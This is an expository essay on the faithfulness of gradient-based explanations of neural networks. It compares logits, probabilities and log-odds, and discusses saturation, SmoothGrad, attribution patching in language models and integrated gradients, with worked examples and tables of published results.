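Suppose a two-class network has logits z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂. At the input (3, 1), the logits are 6 and 4, and the softmax probability of the first class, p₁, is about 0.881. Adding 100x₂ to both logits changes them to 106 and 104 but leaves p₁ the same. The gradient of z₁ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 100), while the difference z₁ − z₂ is still x₁ − x₂, so its gradient is still (1, −1).

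If we raise x₂ from 1 to 1.1 in the altered network, the first logit rises by 10, exactly as its gradient predicts, but the second rises by 10.1, so p₁ falls to 0.870. Someone who read the first logit's gradient as a list of evidence for class 1 would pick x₂ as by far the strongest evidence, even though raising x₂ makes class 1 less probable.

The two networks are functionally equivalent, in Sundararajan and colleagues' sense, if we take the output to be the probabilities, but not if we take it to be the logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that integrated gradients must use probabilities to preserve implementation invariance. A difference of logits would also preserve it, since g cancels there too.

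### What each gradient measures

The log-probability of class c is log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient is ∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, the logit gradient for class c minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients for all classes. Multiplying by p_c gives the gradient of the probability itself.

With two classes, this simplifies to

∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5 and 0.105 at (3, 1), where the probability gradient is therefore (0.105, −0.105). At (11, 1), p₁ is nearly 1, the factor is about 0.000045, and the gradient almost vanishes, which is one form of saturation. This small gradient is accurate, because a slight change to either feature hardly changes the probability there.

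The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their ranking on a single input. But it affects an average of gradients over many inputs, because inputs with uncertain predictions dominate that average.

The *log-odds*, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), avoid the shrinking factor. With two classes they equal z₁ − z₂. With more, their gradient is

∇z_c − Σₖ αₖ∇zₖ, where αₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_c) and k runs over the other classes

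The gradient of a class's log-odds weights each rival class in proportion to its probability. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first class gives the second a weight of 0.73 and the third 0.27. Wang and Wang propose this expression as the "weighted contrast" in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) and prove that it is equivalent to explaining the probability p_c, whose gradient is p_c(1 − p_c) times the weighted contrast.

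| Output | Gradient | Changes if g is added to every logit | When p_c is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_c | ∇z_c | Yes | Need not shrink |
| Difference z_c − zₖ | ∇z_c − ∇zₖ | No | Need not shrink |
| Log-probability log p_c | ∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ | No | Shrinks towards zero |
| Probability p_c | p_c(∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ) | No | Shrinks towards zero |
| Log-odds | ∇z_c − Σₖ αₖ∇zₖ | No | Need not shrink |

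Many two-class networks have only one logit z and apply the logistic function to it to get the probability. That logit is the log-odds, so it can't shift without changing the probability, and the gradient of z is a safe choice for the loan applicant.

Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities and in most cases saw little difference from probabilities. This is expected for a map built from a single gradient, since the two gradients differ only by the factor p_c. Methods that add up gradients along a path can give different results, because p_c changes along the path.

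### Networks that nobody has altered

The trouble may arise only in doctored networks, since the way networks are trained gives some reason to think that the part common to all logits usually stays small. The derivative of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − tᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, and the average logit keeps the small random weights it started with.

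The gradient of a single logit is a poor guide to the decision because it leaves out the rival classes. Wang and Wang tested this on nine image networks, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They nudged every pixel up or down according to the sign of a gradient and recorded the target class's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. Steps along the weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy the most. Steps along the logit gradient raised the logit but did not reliably raise the probability.

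Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and confirmed the pattern after correcting the update rule and the size limit on the nudges, which was 0.003 rather than the published 0.001. They remark that the weighted contrast was expected to succeed, since it points in the direction that raises the probability fastest. This is a fair point, but calculus alone can't predict how far the logit gradient will differ from that direction in a real network, and in this test the difference was large enough to affect the results.

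Subtracting the plain average of the other classes' gradients also cancels any common shift, but it didn't help, because the average gives hundreds of irrelevant classes the same weight as the one serious rival. Wang and Wang found that the resulting maps looked almost the same as the logit maps.

Wang and Wang's clearest example uses Grad-CAM, a popular method that differentiates with respect to the activations of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the channels' activation maps, and usually keeps only the positive part. Wang and Wang also kept the negative part. For a photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network assigned a probability of 0.731 to "northern fulmar" and 0.221 to the correct class. The logit maps for both classes highlighted the bird. Blurring the areas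 marked as negative for "albatross" should have raised that class's probability, but lowered it to below 0.05. When the map was computed from the weighted contrast instead, blurring its negative areas raised the probability to 0.835.

Rudin's nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" may have a similar cause. If the same pixels raise both logits, each map can accurately explain its own logit without showing why the network classified the image as a husky.

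Differentiating the probability also has a practical drawback. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows a photograph that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when applied to the probability but succeeded when applied to the logit. Cai attributes the failure to a vanishing gradient. Rounding probably plays a part too, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish such a probability from 1.

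Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This brings back the original problem, because adding g to every logit also adds g to the sum. Log-odds computed directly from the logits keep their size and don't change when g is added, so they seem the better fix.

Benchmarks haven't shown that any one output is best in general. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. Since the gradients of different outputs measure different things, a higher benchmark score is a weak reason to switch outputs.

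### Logits as a model of the data

If anyone can give a logit any gradient without affecting the predictions, it is puzzling that logit gradients in ordinary networks so often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret look for the reason in a second reading of the logits. Suppose that exp(zᵢ(x)), divided by a constant Z, is the joint probability density of the input x and class i. Dividing by the sum over classes to get the probability of i given x yields the softmax again. If the classes are equally common, then

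log p(x | i) = zᵢ(x) + constant

so the logit gradient is the gradient of a log-density, which statisticians call the *score*. It points towards inputs that are more typical of class i according to this *implicit density model*. (Z has to be finite, which is no difficulty for pixels with a limited range.)

Under this reading, adding g to every logit changes the density the model assigns to each input, but not the class. Rearranging the formula for the log-probability gives z_c = log p_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the last term is the log-density of the input over all classes, up to a constant. The gradient of z_c is therefore the sum of two gradients, one pointing toward inputs that look more like class c than the other classes, and one pointing toward inputs that are more typical across all classes.

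Researchers still use the idea. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) works with joint energy-based models, whose logits define both a classifier and a density over images.

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that logit gradients look meaningful because the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images in each class. To test it, they needed to make the resemblance better or worse at will. They used *score matching*, which trains a model's score to agree with that of the data by minimising the average over the training data of

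trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖²

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density. It is lowest where the log-density curves sharply downwards, and the other term is smallest where the log-density is flat. Minimising both moves the peaks of the density towards the training images. The researchers estimated the trace by adding noise to an image and measuring the change in the logit. They penalised very large values of the trace because training otherwise collapsed.

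They added this term when training an 18-layer ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a second network with the opposite treatment, which they call anti-score-matching, and a third with a penalty on the size of its gradients. For each network, they generated images by starting from random inputs and using gradient ascent on the logit. They judged each implicit density by how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class in these images, a measure they call the GAN-test.

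| Network | Accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Score matching lowered accuracy by nearly six points, although a milder setting reached 75.37% accuracy with a GAN-test score of 85.64%. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks had gradients that looked cleaner and followed the objects more closely, while the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest gradients.

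The researchers then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean colour and recorded the accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. That could just mean the first two are more robust to missing pixels, so the researchers also used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

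This last result supports the hypothesis but casts doubt on the test as a measure of faithfulness. Potyka and colleagues' theorem shows that no other scores describe a network's response to sufficiently small changes better than its own gradient. Another network's gradient can do better on the test only because replacing many pixels is a large change, and perhaps because a gradient that outlines the object is a good guide to which pixels any competent network can do without.

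Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. A network trained with a gradient penalty, which isn't designed to match the data's density, scored higher on the GAN-test than the main score-matched network. The ordinary network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, although the hypothesis was meant to explain the gradients of ordinary networks.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, later compared classifiers' gradients with scores from diffusion models, which are image generators that estimate the score independently of the classifier. The gradients of networks trained to withstand small perturbations resembled those scores, but those of standard networks looked quite different. Too much robustness training reduced both the resemblance and the accuracy. Their revised explanation is that an ideal classifier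 responds only to the parts of an image that distinguish the classes, and that moderately robust networks come close to this. The density hypothesis therefore at best partly explains the gradients of standard networks.

The density reading has a firmer consequence for erasure tests, also called deletion tests. If researchers record the change in a logit, it equals

z_c(x + v) − z_c(x) = log [p(x + v | c) / p(x | c)]

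where v is the change to the image. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that such a test measures how much less typical the image has become under the implicit density, and they recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. In the altered two-class network, setting x₂ to 0 cuts the first logit from 106 to 6, which looks like a catastrophe for class 1. Its probability rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

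### The VGG19 demonstration

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the shift to VGG19, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same for every image.

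They then used Grad-CAM to locate a football on a pitch. On the original network, the map highlighted the ball. On the altered one, the map made from logits highlighted the upper left corner instead, and it still did when they chose the class "maze" or used a photograph of a dog. The maps made from probabilities didn't change.

It is slightly odd that the highlight appears only in the corner. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so by the standard definition the shift should give every channel a little extra weight and brighten the map wherever activations are strong. The exact pictures may depend on the implementation, but it follows algebraically that the logit gradients change and the probability gradients don't, so a few examples are enough to illustrate this.

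Further training wouldn't remove the added connection, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Someone with access to a repository of models could insert such a connection, and comparing predictions wouldn't reveal it.

Lerma and Lucas distinguish this case from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a network recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on horse photographs. A saliency map that highlights the watermark is right and reveals a fault in the network. In the altered VGG19, the added connection has no influence on the classification, so the map reveals nothing about how the network classifies.

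### What the shift refutes

The derivative in the altered two-class network is correct, since intervening to raise x₂ by one unit raises the class 1 logit by 100. The mistake is to conclude from this that x₂ is a reason the network chose class 1. That choice depends on how the logits compare, and one logit's gradient contains no information about the others.

Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own". They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients or, failing that, to use score-matched or gradient-penalised networks. The claim is reasonable if the question is about the classification. The advice is stricter than necessary, since subtracting one logit gradient from another removes the arbitrary part without retraining the network.

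They also argue that the gradient of the loss is unreliable, which would count against log-probabilities too, because the loss for a class is −log p_c. If we add a ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 but its slope can change by as much as 100. This problem differs from the shift, which leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. The ripple changes them slightly and makes the function very steep over tiny distances. The new gradient describes that function correctly, but only for input changes too small to matter.

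For most questions about a decision, the best output to differentiate is the logit difference between the chosen class and a named rival, or the log-odds of the chosen class when no single rival stands out. The probability is best for measuring how much the reported confidence would change. A single logit is suitable only when the logit itself is being studied.

### A check to run

Explanation software doesn't always make clear which output it uses. Wang and Wang say that users of two popular packages, Captum and TorchRay, often explain logits with methods designed for probabilities, because PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final softmax. A user can check which output is being explained by adding the same multiple of one input feature to every logit, confirming that the probabilities haven't changed, and running the explanation again. If that feature's score changes by more than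 rounding error, the explanation is not about the probabilities.

The claim can then be tested on the original network by moving the input a short distance along the gradient and comparing the logit, log-odds and probability before and after. Computing the log-odds from the logits, as z_c − log Σₖ exp(zₖ) over the other classes, avoids rounding. In the altered two-class network, a step of (0.002, 0.1) from (3, 1) follows the first logit's gradient and raises that logit by about 10, but the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.902. A step of about the same length along (1, −1) raises them to 2.14. If the logit rises while the log-odds fall, the map should be described as an explanation of the logit, and a new one computed for the decision.

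## How far from the input the gradient stays accurate

The gradient predicts the effect of a change as if the network's output were a straight-line function of its input. For an output f, an input x and a change v, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + v) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ½ vᵀHv + remainder

where H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives at x. The first two terms are the gradient's prediction. The third measures how the slope changes along v, and for small changes it makes up most of the error. Doubling the length of v doubles the predicted change but quadruples this error. The accuracy of a gradient therefore depends on the length and direction of the step and on how sharply the function bends, and the gradient contains no information about the bending.

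### Linear regions

In a ReLU network, every hidden unit is either on or off, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a *linear region*, within which the Hessian is zero and the gradient's prediction is exact. All of the error comes from crossing the boundaries between regions, where a unit switches and the gradient jumps.

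The two-unit network, f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1), has an output of 1.5 and a gradient of (2, −1) at the input (1, 0.5). If we set x₂ to 2, the gradient predicts an output of 0, but the actual output is −1. The second unit switches on at x₂ = 1, and from there the output falls by 2 per unit instead of 1. At x₂ = 2 the first unit switches off and the slope returns to −1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 at both x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ = 3, so someone who checked only those two points could miss the steeper stretch between them.

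Anyone with the weights can compute how far the gradient's prediction stays exact. Within a region, the value entering each ReLU is also a linear function of the input, so the distance to the point where that unit switches is the absolute value divided by the length of its gradient. At (1, 0.5), the distances are 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second, so the gradient is exact for any change shorter than 0.5, in any direction.

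In a large network, the nearest boundary is likely to be very close to the input, but crossing it may hardly matter because one unit among thousands usually changes the slope only slightly. The gradient is guaranteed to be accurate up to that boundary and may remain a good approximation well beyond it.

### Saturation and zero gradients

An output can also level off smoothly. For f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. The output has nearly saturated by x = 1, so the gradient there is only 0.034, and using it to measure the feature's contribution would understate that contribution by a factor of about 30. The gradient at 0 is 5, which would overstate the contribution by a factor of about 5.

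The gradient is as accurate on the flat part of this curve as on the steep part. At both x = 0 and x = 1, raising x by 0.01 changes the output by about 2.5% less than the gradient predicts. The mistake is to use the effect of a small step from x = 1 to judge the effect of the large step up to x = 1.

A gradient of exactly zero for a feature shows only that a small enough change to that feature alone will have a negligible effect compared with the size of the change. It doesn't show that the network ignores the feature, which would require a zero derivative at every input, or that removing the feature is safe. For example, f = max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at the input (3, 2.9). Raising x₂ by 1 lifts the output from 3 to 3.9, despite its zero derivative. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 0.1, because x₂ becomes the maximum, whereas extrapolating linearly from the gradient gives a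 fall of 3.

### Why neighbouring pixels and inputs get different gradients

Many image networks compute thousands of maxima in their max-pooling layers, which divide a grid of activations into small windows and pass on only the largest value in each. Backpropagation gives the position of that value the whole derivative and the others zero, which makes the gradient look grainy and chequered. Average-pooling would share the derivative equally across the window.

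In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the grain in saliency maps to max-pooling. They measured how much of the gradient's variation was at high spatial frequencies, meaning abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. In a ResNet50, this share rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training wasn't the cause, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the result. They also attributed some of the grain to striding, in which a layer skips positions as it moves across the image.

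FORGrad removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. The cut-off is chosen for each architecture and attribution method, using training images, to maximise a score based on inserting and deleting pixels. The filtered gradient was tested for whether it still described the network by using it to predict the output at slightly changed inputs. Its error was very close to that of the full gradient and smaller than the errors of three controls: an all-zero gradient, a shuffled gradient and random noise.

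This result depends on which changes one tries. A gradient filtered in this way gives the same prediction for a change as the full gradient gives for a filtered version of that change. The filtered gradient is therefore as good as the original for brightening a whole patch, but it can be badly wrong for a single pixel. Muzellec and colleagues call the high frequencies artifacts, which seems too strong, since the zeros from max-pooling are correct derivatives. Still, someone who only wants to know about patches loses little by filtering out the high frequencies.

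The filter also improved scores on the insertion and deletion test, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had tuned the cut-off to that kind of score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still describes gradient methods as fast but usually low-scoring on such tests, especially for convolutional networks. The low scores are unsurprising because these tests replace many pixels at once.

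Depth can make gradients vary sharply even without pooling. The function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row produces a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. The output stays between 0 and 1, but the gradient changes sign each time x moves by about 0.001.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi and colleagues found that in plain feedforward ReLU networks the correlation between the gradients at different inputs decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay considerably. They mainly analysed networks before training, so their results don't establish how much of this effect remains afterwards.

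### Maps that change while the prediction stands

If gradients vary this sharply, a tiny change to an image may alter its saliency map without changing the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou found perturbations too small for people to notice that substantially rearranged the map but kept the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), picked a target map in advance and found a small perturbation that produced a map close to it while the network's output stayed nearly constant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, regard this kind of manipulation as well documented.

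Over a small step v, the gradient of a smooth function changes by about Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A tiny step can therefore change the gradient map substantially only if some second derivatives are large. In a ReLU network, jumps in the gradient at the boundaries between linear regions have the same effect. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed such changes to the curvature of the network's function and found that smoothing the ReLUs made explanations harder to manipulate.

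Defenders of gradients can reply, much as Potyka and colleagues do, that a faithful explanation of an unstable function must be unstable too. In the zigzag, two inputs 0.001 apart can have slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, and a method that gave both the same score would be wrong about at least one. By the same reasoning, the map of a manipulated image is the correct gradient at that image.

The reply shows that the derivative is correct, but it doesn't explain why the network labelled the picture a dog. If an imperceptible change to the picture rearranges the map, the map describes only the effects of imperceptible changes, so it doesn't justify the much broader claim that the network relied on the ears. The instability also lets anyone who can slightly adjust an input choose between explanations without changing the decision. People who publish a map can test for this instability by adding a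 little noise to the input several times, recomputing the map each time and reporting how much it varies.

### SmoothGrad and the blurred network

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with different random noise ε added. It is often taken for a way to clean up the gradient, but it is the gradient of a different function:

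E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x. A finite number of copies gives an estimate of this gradient, and more copies give a better estimate.

In the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 on each feature, the first unit is on for 91% of noisy copies and the second for 16%. SmoothGrad weights each unit's gradient by the fraction of copies in which the unit is on, so the scores are 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 for x₁ and −0.91 − 0.16 = −1.07 for x₂. The plain gradient gives 2 and −1.

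With Gaussian noise, these scores are also the slopes of the linear function that best fits the network's outputs on the noisy copies, as measured by mean squared error. SmoothGrad is therefore closely related to LIME. The plain gradient is most accurate for sufficiently small changes, while SmoothGrad's scores are most accurate on average for random changes of size σ. In the middle of the zigzag, noise with σ = 0.01 gives a SmoothGrad score of practically zero. This is a fair summary of the average effect of random changes of that size, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a change of 0.0001. A SmoothGrad map should therefore come with its σ, since each value of σ blurs the network differently.

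### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, count any such blurring as a loss of faithfulness. They regard many attribution methods as taking the gradient of a smoother surrogate f̃ instead of the network f. They define the *explanation gap* as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

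G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The plain gradient has a gap of zero, because its surrogate is the network itself. For most other methods nobody has an explicit surrogate f̃, so the researchers use a proxy for the gap, the absolute difference between the method's *expected frequency* and that of the plain gradient. To calculate a map's expected frequency, they convert its scores to ranks, break the map down into spatial frequencies and average those frequencies, weighted by power. Grainier maps have a higher expected frequency.

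They argue that the grain in a gradient map comes from the network and isn't noise. They support this with a theorem linking the finest detail in the map to sharp changes in the network's function, for data whose neighbouring features are highly correlated, such as images. To test the link, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. They replaced ReLU with softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which is smooth for small β and approaches ReLU as β grows. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency rose on average with β.

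The table gives their results for Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The softplus network has β = 0.9.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

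The softplus network's plain gradient had no gap and was smoother than any of the ReLU network's maps. On standard ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM had the largest gaps, 0.130 for a ResNet50 and 0.041 for a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's gaps on the same two networks were 0.017 and 0.001.

A large value of the proxy shows that the map differs from the gradient, but the two can also differ when the value is small. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the proxy's insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but it means that moving the highlight from the dog to the lawn would leave the gap unchanged. The low values for integrated gradients are therefore no evidence that those maps resemble the plain gradient. The definition also penalises SmoothGrad for describing changes of size σ, even when someone asked about changes of that size.

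The softplus result is more useful because it removes grain from the gradient without substituting another function at the explanation stage. The researchers stopped training at the same accuracy for each data set to keep the comparison fair. But the smooth gradient belongs to the softplus network, so the result helps someone still choosing an architecture, not someone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use.

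### Checking predictions inside language models

Researchers who study language models often need to know the effect of a large change, and they can measure it directly with *activation patching*. They run a model on two prompts, replace one internal activation in the first run with its value from the second, and record the change in an output. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, paired with one about Beijing. The output is the log-probability of "Spain", the right answer to the Barcelona prompt.

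*Attribution patching* uses a gradient to predict how a model's output would change if an activation were swapped for another value. If a is the activation, δ the difference between its two values and M the output, the predicted change is ∇ₐM·δ. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a prediction for every component. Without this method, each activation would have to be swapped separately, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

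Early comparisons suggested that attribution patching predicts the size of effects poorly. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared predicted and real effects for connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The predictions explained 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The paper concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't support this. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which gives an ordinary least-squares line a slope of about 0.52 even when both sets of scores are equally spread out.

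The connections with the most extreme predictions provide better evidence. As their activations moved gradually from one value to the other, the output curve levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change, as it does for 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 0. Even so, ranking connections by the predictions recovered known circuits better overall than an established method that actually swaps activations, which shows that poor estimates of size can still produce a useful ranking.

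Syed and colleagues also had to avoid using the KL divergence as the output, a popular choice that measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original run. The KL divergence is zero before any swap and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero for every component, however large the effect of actually swapping it.

### Effects that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large real effects but small predicted ones, and identified two causes. The first is saturated attention. An attention head uses a softmax to weight each token. If one token's score is 5 above that of its only rival, its weight is 0.993 and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0066. Lowering the score by 10 cuts the weight by 0.987, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.066. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient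 only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by just 10%, it predicts −0.99 for that part and 0.01 overall, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. This recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

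On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other methods tested, and the corrected version did better still. The test included confirming each candidate by actually swapping its activations, so the results depended more on choosing good candidates than on estimating the size of their effects accurately.

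### Newer comparisons

Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, suspected that much of its error came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the model to work without it. Attribution patching was no more accurate than before, which suggests that the error comes from other nonlinearities.

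Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five components with the largest real effects, averaged the absolute errors of the predictions and divided by the range of the real effects. The results were between 7.41% and 68.65%. They then added the second-order Taylor term, ½δᵀHδ, to each prediction, either once for the whole swap or in five smaller steps. Computing this term did not require the full Hessian. The table shows some of their results. In the "names" task, the model has to identify who receives a drink or a gift; in "numbers", it has to give a larger number than one given in the prompt; and in "facts", it has to recall a fact.

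| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2, numbers | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The single correction made the estimate less accurate for Pythia on the names task because the swap was too large for it. The same happens with 1 − exp(−5x) when x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 5, and the correction subtracts 12.5, so the estimate is a fall of 7.5, while the true change is a rise of 0.993. Splitting the change into five equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and correction at each, gives an estimated rise of 0.79, and ten steps give 0.95.

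The facts results are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient at ten points along Pythia's swap still left an error of 63.91%, although an average over enough points must equal the real effect. Either the output changes very sharply between the points, or the predictions and the real swaps differ for some reason other than curvature. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to curvature in the layers after the swap, which fits the names results well but doesn't explain most of the error on the facts task.

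They also propose a warning score, the size of the Taylor correction divided by the size of the gradient's prediction. For 1 − exp(−5x), the score is 2.5 whether x goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, far above their recommended threshold of 0.3. In GPT-2, the score was 1.32 for an attention head that ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of predictions with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged predictions had errors that large. The models they tested use smooth activations. In a plain ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear region, so the score is also zero and would not flag the error at x₂ = 2 in the two-unit network.

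Accuracy in one model also doesn't reliably predict accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared predicted and real effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type tested, but their real effect was negative. For the other perturbations, its predictions were reasonably accurate in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

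Accuracy also depends on where along the swap the researcher takes the gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the gradient halfway through a swap closely predicted the real effects at the position where the model gives its answer. On what the paper calls mirrored sets, the usual gradient, taken at the start of the swap, had about twice the error of the halfway gradient, with the opposite sign. Calculus gives the same ratio when researchers make each swap in both directions, because averaging the slopes at the two ends produces about −2 times the error of using the slope in the middle.

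Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove the error either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) found that a component's errors often have the same sign from one prompt to the next. In one GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The researchers measured each component's typical error using real swaps on a few prompts, then used it to correct the estimates for other prompts. This reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but on the names task it raised the error by 52% for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

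Real swaps can also correct the predictions for a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 256 swaps per layer in Gemma-2-9B, using some to check the largest predictions and the rest to sample neurons with predictions of all sizes. They then shifted every unchecked prediction by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest predictions. Shifting by the median error of the largest predictions instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings, so the sample has to include components with small predictions.

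## Explaining a large change with integrated gradients

People often ask about a large change, such as why one applicant scored 0.8 when a typical applicant scores 0.3. Explaining this difference requires gradients along the whole path from the typical record to the applicant's, not just the gradient at the applicant's record. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method for this, *integrated gradients*, in their paper on axioms. It follows a straight line from a reference input, the *baseline*, to the input being explained, and adds up the effects of the short steps along the way.

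### Adding up short steps

Let x′ be the baseline and x the input. The points on the line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. Call the output at each point g(α). By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

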